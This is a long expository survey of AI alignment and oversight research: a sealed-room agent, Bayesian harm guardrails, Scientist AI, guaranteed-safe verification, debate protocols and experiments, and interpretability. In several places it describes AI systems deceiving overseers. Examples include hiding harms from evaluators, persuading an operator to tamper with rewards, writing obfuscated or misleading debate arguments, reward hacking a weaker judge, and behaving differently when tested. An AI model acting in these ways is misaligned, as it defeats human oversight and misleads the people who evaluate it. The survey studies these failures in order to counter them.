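Asking people to judge the results does not solve this. An AI might show someone pictures of possible worlds and ask which they prefer. They would rank a world low if the news showed mass graves, but might not notice killings that the pictures did not show. The AI could then learn to keep killings out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions directly also fails if they cannot work out the consequences, or if their models of the world cannot represent the action. For example, someone in the Middle Ages could not have given a useful opinion on genetic engineering.

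Some variables can be translated between agents' models. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent can guarantee that its variable has a counterpart in another agent's model, provided that both agents make the same predictions. Once the variable is known, separate parts of the world must not help predict each other, and each part alone must be enough to work out the variable. The bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions if two people each record a long series of its flips. Neither record helps predict the other once the bias is known, and either record is enough to estimate the bias accurately.

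*Natural Latents* also suggests that systems with limited capacity for passing on information will often represent such variables, which would give people and AIs some shared concepts. This is still an intuition, and nobody has shown that happiness or fairness meets the conditions.

### An agent in a sealed room

Other proposals give the AI a goal directly and rely on its uncertainty, or on limits to what it can gain, to keep it safe. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) argue in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that AIXI would eventually try to seize control of its own rewards. They describe an agent that also has unlimited computing power but should have no reason to do this.

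Cohen and colleagues study an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types in rewards. The agent maximizes only the rewards in the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all remaining rewards are zero, so the agent cannot influence the outside world in time to benefit from it. A human mentor sometimes chooses actions in its place, but less often as the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

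To be safe, the agent also has to believe that influencing the outside world is useless. Its experience is consistent with rewards being either what the operator types or what the computer's memory contains. If the agent believed the second explanation, it might try to persuade the operator to do something after leaving the room that would change the stored rewards. The two explanations make the same predictions until somebody tampers with the memory, so the agent can't use evidence to distinguish them before then.

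Cohen and colleagues use the prior to favor the harmless explanation. They penalize models for the memory they use during an episode but allow unlimited memory between episodes. A harmless model can calculate what happened outside after the episode ends, but a dangerous one has to track the outside world during the episode. If each extra memory cell divides a model's starting weight by ten, a dangerous model that needs ten more cells than a harmless one starts with a ten-billionth of the harmless model's weight. It keeps that disadvantage as long as both models predict equally well.

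The probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models provably approaches 1 as the penalty on memory becomes more severe. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and that every sufficiently accurate dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. It also requires the exact posterior (the credences that Bayes's rule gives after all the evidence), because the agent has to find the most probable model among all computable ones. A neural network trained to predict rewards could fit the data equally well with a harmless or a dangerous model, and the theorem does not determine which one it would learn.

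The room still weakens any agent's incentive to seek power, but it doesn't make the agent honest, because the agent earns rewards for convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal, an idea they take from work on AI debate.

The ideal agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a universal Bayesian prior to recognize when pursuing its goal is risky, and then hands control to a trusted mentor. The paper proves that, when acting on its own, the agent will not cause any given event with a short description until a mentor has. It leaves computable approximations to future work.

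### Limits on the probability of harm

A separate system could also check each action before an agent takes it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, show how such a guardrail could limit the risk even when the true theory of the world is unknown. The guardrail blocks an action if any theory that is still plausible predicts too high a probability of harm.

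To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail lists them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including that theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 1% |
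| B | 30% | 33% | 20% |
| C | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 50% |

If α is 0.1, the guardrail keeps theories A and B and uses a harm estimate of 20%. If α is 0.01, it keeps all four theories and uses 50%. A weighted average over the theories would give 8%.

The proof relies on the fact that when a true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior probability never rises on average. The posterior probability therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. If α is smaller than δ times the starting value, the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is on the list, the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk.

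The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among the hypotheses, so an agent that knew only the 40% and 60% coins from the earlier example would get no guarantee about a fair coin. The value of α must also be tiny if the true theory is complicated. If that theory takes 1,000 bits to describe, its starting probability under a Solomonoff-style prior is about 10^−301, and α must be below 10^−303 for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability. With α that small, unless the evidence has ruled out nearly all the alternatives, the list could contain far more theories than an agent with 10^100 operations could check, and some of them would predict disaster from almost any action.

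Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a small simulated game with 1,024 possible reward rules, few enough to calculate the exact probabilities. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too large. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged over all the theories.

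In a larger world, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the proof does not cover its errors. If the network underestimates the true theory's probability, that theory can drop off the list without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues call this an open problem, along with the possibility that the agent learns to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. The attacks on KataGo show that a neural network's errors can be found and exploited.

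### The Scientist AI

LawZero, a research organization founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, a design meant to account for imperfect training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the probability of statements about the world. Its training data distinguish between "this is true" and "someone wrote this", so the network does not have to treat claims as facts or learn to imitate the people who made them. Training rewards the network only for coming closer to the exact Bayesian answers on a fixed set of data, not for what happens after people use its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much.

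The paper says the exact answers are intractable to compute in general. It assumes that, with enough training, the network's answers get close to the exact ones for nearly all the questions people ask, and its argument that the network will be accurate depends on this assumption. It does not prove that any practical training method achieves this.

The safety argument does not need the network to be exact at any particular stage of training. It groups all possible networks by how far their answers are from the Bayesian ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and let C be the most that training multiplies such a share. Then

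chance that training produces a dangerous network ≤ C × R

If at most one network in 10^12 is dangerous and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance that a trained network is dangerous is at most one in a billion. These numbers are invented, and the paper contains no measurements of either quantity for a real network.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the kind of disaster they consider requires the network to underestimate risk on many occasions in a coordinated way. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a network for causing the disaster. The argument about R is plausible for networks with random weights, but the argument about C is weaker because errors in a trained network often have a common cause. KataGo was never rewarded for losing, yet it misjudged ring after ring because of the same gap left by its training. A risk estimator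 with a similar gap could underestimate one kind of danger every time.

The paper excludes from its scope harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. It also excludes misuse, attacks through misleading questions, and the safety of agents built on top of the network. As of July 2026, the design was still largely theoretical. The paper gives requirements for converting ordinary text into the two kinds of statement, but no complete algorithm.

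### Proofs about a world model

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader research program called guaranteed safe AI. Such a system has a world model, a specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy could lead to them. The guarantee may be a strict proof or a limit on the probability of harm. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues studied in 2024 is one possible verifier.

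This approach makes good use of limited computation because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that a neural network could propose proofs and ordinary, reliable software could check them, so nobody would have to trust the network. AI systems proved several long-standing conjectures in 2026, so finding the proofs may not be the main obstacle.

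But a proof of safety applies only to the world model, which is an approximation. If the model leaves out a way for a pipe to burst, even a flawless proof does not cover that risk. Supporters can reply that the model does not have to be exact if it includes a conservative limit on its errors. Suppose a tank is at a pressure of 5 bar and must stay below 10. According to the model, each pumping step adds 1 bar, and the true increase is never more than 0.2 bar higher. After four steps the pressure is at most 5 + 4 × 1.2 = 9.8 bar, so four steps are safe even if the model is wrong about each one. A fifth step could bring it to 11 bar, so the verifier would reject a five-step plan.

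The proof then covers a set of possible worlds, much like a hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism, and applies as long as the real world is in that set. This works well when errors grow slowly and engineers can measure the worst case. It works less well in chaotic systems such as pinball, where any valid error limit soon becomes too wide to be useful unless the agent can keep measuring and correcting.

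The error limit also needs evidence. Engineers might measure a pump thousands of times and never see an increase above 1.2 bar, but an AI looking for ways to fill the tank faster might run the pump in a way nobody tested. For a human society, nobody knows how to state a limit that is both reliable and narrow enough to be useful. Bengio and colleagues called it an open question whether and how anyone could carry out the whole program.

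### Whether to start with unlimited computation

Many of these proposals start with an agent that nobody could run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, has defended this method, which he calls unbounded analysis. He argues that if nobody can write a program that would solve a problem on an impossibly large computer, people do not yet understand what the problem is.

One of his examples is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside, was a fraud. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because the moves of a game do not follow from one another like the steps of a calculation. A faster machine would not have helped Poe, who had no idea what it should calculate. Shannon knew in 1950 that a program could search through the possible moves, although no computer beat the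 world champion in a match until 1997. Cohen and colleagues defend their intractable agent in the same way, arguing that nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero before the idea of searching through moves and replies.

Another argument for the method is that any program that runs on a real computer would also run on a larger one, so a practical solution to a problem is also a solution with unlimited computation. If nobody can find a solution that uses unlimited computation, it is premature to look for an efficient one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result, for example, shows that better algorithms alone will not separate goals from errors.

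Critics answer that computing limits change the problem. An agent with unlimited computation never has to decide what to think about, and it can simulate any system it wants to check. If it wanted to design a successor it could trust, it could simulate the successor exactly, but only if the successor were smaller than itself. This approach leaves out the difficult case, in which an agent has to trust something more capable than itself. Yudkowsky recognizes this danger and recommends adding the missing difficulty to the problem as a requirement. He also accepts that mistakes are easier to miss when nobody can run the program.

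Unlimited computation can make alignment harder as well as easier. An AI that could search every possible plan would find any flaw in the goal that people gave it, while a real AI would find only some. A method that keeps a real AI safe might therefore fail for an unlimited one. In that case, solving the problem for real AIs would not imply solving it for unlimited ones, because the larger computer would run a more dangerous AI as well as the safety method. Developers could then align real AIs without ever solving the unlimited version.

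However, they would need to predict which flaws a real AI would miss. This is hard, as KataGo's developers found when new attacks got past their defenses.

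## Checking and explaining systems that out-compute their overseers

Developers who cannot predict an AI's mistakes can still check its work, and checking an answer may take far less computation than finding it. For example, if a more powerful system gives an overseer the two prime factors of a large number, the overseer can confirm them with one multiplication.

Many answers have no such short proof. If an AI recommends a move in Go, whether it is the best move depends on the whole tree of possible replies, which no person can read. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that a second AI attack the answer while a person judges the exchange. Suppose someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice, the first AI, suggests Alaska, and Bob, the second, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited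 one takes two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each debater has a reason to bring up the most damaging fact about the other's answer. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### Debate between perfect players

A judge limited to polynomial time can settle problems in P unaided, and problems in NP if someone supplies a proof. Each further round of argument and reply extends this range. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power and assumes the judge is a program that makes no errors.

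Suppose, for example, the question is how many primes there are below 2^332, or about 10^100. Alice gives a total and says how many are in the lower half of the range, which together fix the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits it in the same way. After 332 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

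But the judge's work is easy only because the debaters have done a huge amount of computation. Alice has to know the correct counts, and Bob has to know which half is wrong. The fastest method Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10^50 steps for a range this large.

### Limiting the honest side's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) reduces the computation that the honest debater needs. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the computation takes T steps, the debaters need about T log T steps, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because no amount of computing can make a correct step incorrect.

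The theorem covers only computations that a person could have verified by reading the complete write-up. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that people always give the same answer to the same question.

A second theorem allows human answers to vary at random. Small errors could then add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that if the chance of each human answer shifts by at most some amount, the chance of the final conclusion must shift by less than K times that amount. The judge needs a number of human judgements proportional to K², and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. For an argument of T steps, K can be as large as roughly T, but the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of T. Even when K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million human judgements with the constants in the published protocol.

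The judge spends even less time reading than these results suggest. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to read. For a circuit of s logic gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, because Bob's message names one gate and the judge looks up that gate's output and its two inputs. A judge could settle a dispute about a computation of 10^100 gates by reading 336 bits, although Alice would first have to write down all 10^100 outputs.

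The write-up can also be a problem for much smaller computations. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, while the version people could follow is too long for the AI to produce. The debaters would then have to expand only the disputed parts, as in the prime-counting example.

### Flaws that neither side can find

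Expanding only the disputed parts works if the honest debater can tell where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can locate the error. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which, for smaller and smaller ranges, could factor the number.

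Barnes and Christiano also ran debates between people about physics problems, such as a ball on a string, and found that they could construct obfuscated arguments for every problem they were studying. A judge who became suspicious of this particular argument could therefore still face others. The dishonest debater kept adding plausible subclaims without knowing which were false. Honest arguments were often long and complicated too, and the judge saw nearly the same thing in both cases, with one debater saying there was probably a mistake somewhere and the other saying there probably wasn't.

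Checking random steps of an argument is likely to find a flaw only if there are many flaws. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, checking 1,000 of them finds the error 0.1% of the time. If 1,000 steps are wrong, the same number of checks finds at least one error about 63% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can justify trust in an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They think many important decisions have no such argument to support them, because experts often rely on intuitions they learned from experience and cannot explain to a layperson.

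### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last round. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong.

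Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the numbers below its square root into four ranges. As far as either debater can tell, the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of them, so Bob gives each range a 75% chance of containing no factor. In a one-round version, Alice might pick a range at random and say that his estimate is too low. She gains 0.25 in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the fourth, so on average she gains nothing. Her obfuscation no longer helps her, because to gain from the flaw she would have to find out which range contains the factor.

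One half of the main theorem protects against a dishonest Alice. Whatever she does, some Bob who uses only moderately more computation than Alice can keep her average reward close to what her share of correct answers would earn. This guarantee holds even if nobody can answer her subclaims.

The other half is that an honest Alice can win, but under stricter conditions. She must be able to answer every subquestion that comes up, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to change that conclusion, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be right has ρ = 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could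 be enough to overturn its conclusion.

Bob can defeat an unstable argument by slightly doubting many of its steps, even if every step is true. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, including many of the long, delicate ones that made obfuscation a problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error. They corrected their definition of stability in 2026, after three new co-authors found a mistake in an earlier proof.

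"Moderately more computation" can still be a lot. If Alice splits each claim into q parts, Bob's work includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two parts and about 10^92 for a hundred. The reward for honesty also shrinks with each level of the argument, so Bob's estimates must be more precise. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, guaranteeing that Alice answers correctly at least 95% of the time multiplies Bob's work by about 2 × 10^17. It also requires each condition on Alice's arguments to fail for at most about one question in 400 million.

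### How judges respond to debates

All these theorems assume that a human can judge one small step correctly. In most experiments, the judge reads a complete debate instead, so the results reveal more about how people and models respond to arguments than about these protocols.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known scientific developments. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the arguments. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

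| Judges and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one-sided advice | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people, but advice from a single AI did not. Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% accuracy is still a weak signal for training an AI. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

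Skillful presentation can also sway judges, whichever side is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one side's speeches in debates about detective stories, adding unnecessary jargon or logical fallacies, for example, and gave the debates to 369 people to judge. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the average rewrite might have a smaller effect. But training a debater would select for persuasive speeches in much the same way.

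When the judge is a weaker AI, whether debate helps depends on the models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just repeating them. A single critique produced almost all of the gain, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

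The weakest judges may do better if the two advisers try to resolve their disagreement together instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this format beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for two stronger ones. A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others, cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but oversight became less likely to succeed in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

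Training is a harder test than a single debate, because the debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. When the same model also learned to criticize solutions, its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and then stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

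That benefit depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players. They describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

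### How much communication agreement takes

Debate is one way for a person and an AI to reach the same conclusion. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication any such method needs. N agents, some human and some AI, have M tasks. Each task has a function that assigns every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1, such as how acceptable it would be to leave a machine in that state. Each agent has its own prior and its own information, and the agents take turns sending messages about the value they expect for each task. They agree if, on every task, the expectations of any two agents end up within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

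Some tasks and priors require any method to exchange at least about

M N² log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are ideal reasoners. If D is the largest number of states in any task, ideal reasoners can always reach agreement after about

M N² D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. Suppose there are two agents and ten tasks, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1. Ignoring constants, the second term is 1.3 billion messages. The first is about 42 million if the world has 20 yes-or-no features, but more than 10^101 if it has 332.

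The lower bound does not contain D, so it leaves open whether a better method could avoid that cost. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves a lower bound that grows with D, but only for methods in which the agents first build a shared prior in a particular way and no message changes their beliefs too abruptly. If the agents already share a prior, D hardly matters. The paper recounts Aaronson's proof that two such agents need only about 1/(δε²) messages, or 1,000 in this example, however large the world is.

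Bounded agents have to estimate one another's expectations by sampling. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the time they need to agree, which grows exponentially with D, N and M. Even for one task, two agents with a shared prior, and ε = δ = ½, the bound has about 19 trillion digits. It applies to only one way of imitating ideal reasoners, and real agents might agree much sooner. A separate lower bound for this type of sampling method shows that two agents who disagree only about extremely rare states may need a number of samples exponential in D to notice.

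Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large worlds, because overseers will miss rare states in which an AI does something harmful. The proof supports this for overseers who rely on samples, but not for overseers who can work out what happens in rare states from the structure of the system. Agreement also does not guarantee alignment, since agents whose estimates match may all be wrong.

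The recommended remedy is to narrow the task. People could agree on a small set of values for AI systems instead of trying to specify every value, which reduces M. They could deliberately search the states where mistakes would be dangerous, which reduces D. They could also agree only on which action is best, or on a measure of risk, without matching every expectation. In the example, cutting the relevant features from 332 to 20 makes the first term smaller than the second, but someone has to know which features are safe to ignore.

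### Explaining a network instead of sampling it

Overseers who use a network's structure to explain its behavior have to do so with less work than running it on every input. Suppose a network does something dangerous on one input in 10^12, only when twelve conditions hold at once, and each condition holds on a tenth of inputs. Random testing would need around 10^12 runs to find one case. An overseer who knew the conditions could estimate how often each one holds from a few thousand runs and multiply the frequencies. The result would be wrong if the conditions tended to occur together, so the overseer would also need to know how they are related.

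The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, is trying to make this kind of reasoning systematic. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. If each input to an AND gate has a 50% chance of being 1, the first estimate is that the output has a 25% chance of being 1. If someone then notices that the inputs come from the same wire, the estimate rises to 50%. A heuristic explanation is a list of such connections. Unlike a proof, it can be overturned if someone notices another connection.

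Such explanations are useful only if surprising behavior always has one. Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a precise version of this hope for reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and a random circuit should turn about one in 2^n of them into an output that also ends in n zeros. A circuit that never does so is therefore very surprising. For n = 10, a random circuit should do so for about 1,000 inputs, and the chance that it does so for none is around 10^-445.

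The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has this surprising property, there is a short explanation that a fast program can check. The program may wrongly accept some circuits without the property, but it must reject at least 99% of random circuits, whatever explanation it is given. If it could never make this mistake, every such explanation would amount to a short proof, and most theorists doubt that short proofs always exist. For n = 167, checking the inputs one by one would take more than 10^100 runs, so a short explanation would be very useful. But even if the conjecture is true, there may be no way to find the explanation. ARC hopes to build explanations during training, while the network's structure is forming.

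ARC's methods have to compete with ordinary testing. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outcomes in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC found that extrapolating from small language models' internal activity gave better estimates of a rare outcome's probability than random sampling did, but searching for inputs that produced the outcome worked better still. In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. In early 2026 it published a challenge to do this for a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers and has 432 parameters, compared with about 1.5 billion in GPT-2 XL.

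### Whether complex agents have shortcuts

Some critics doubt that anyone will find such explanations for advanced AI. A process is computationally irreducible if no method predicts its result faster than running it. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, argues that the interaction between an advanced AI and its surroundings will probably be irreducible, as interactions in ecosystems seem to be. If so, detailed study of the AI's internals could not replace running it in the environment where it will be used, and running it there could be too dangerous.

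It is hard to show that a process is irreducible, because a shortcut may exist that nobody has found. The cellular automaton Rule 102 seems to require hundreds of thousands of updates until one notices that most of them cancel out. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, hardness results do rule out a general method of fast inspection, because someone can hide behavior in a network so well that no such method will find it. But these results concern networks built to resist inspection, and ordinary training may not produce anything so well hidden.

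Also, irreducibility would rule out only predictions of every detail. According to the essay, coarse models can work, as when physicists predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, but their predictions are likely to be narrow. A commenter replied that a narrow prediction may be all an overseer needs. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it searches and evaluates positions can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find the part of a network that detects whether the network is being tested, change that part's output and see whether the network starts to behave badly. The commenter called this example unrealistically optimistic but saw nothing in the essay's argument to rule it out.

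*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no set of readable rules can fully describe a language model. The paper argues that such rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applies rules written by specialists, and that expert systems are much less capable than language models. But those systems were limited by what specialists could write down, so their failure is weak evidence about longer or better sets of rules. Cheng also cites a theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong on some inputs. An overseer can tolerate these errors if they concern, for instance, the choice between two synonyms, but they become a serious problem if nobody knows where they are.

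Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards coarser explanations. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult, and that the team would now favor safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text had been more successful, and Anthropic already used monitors based on them, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defense. A readable description can still be wrong. An overseer who cannot read the activity directly needs another way to test the description, such as editing the activity and checking whether the model's behavior changes as the description implies.
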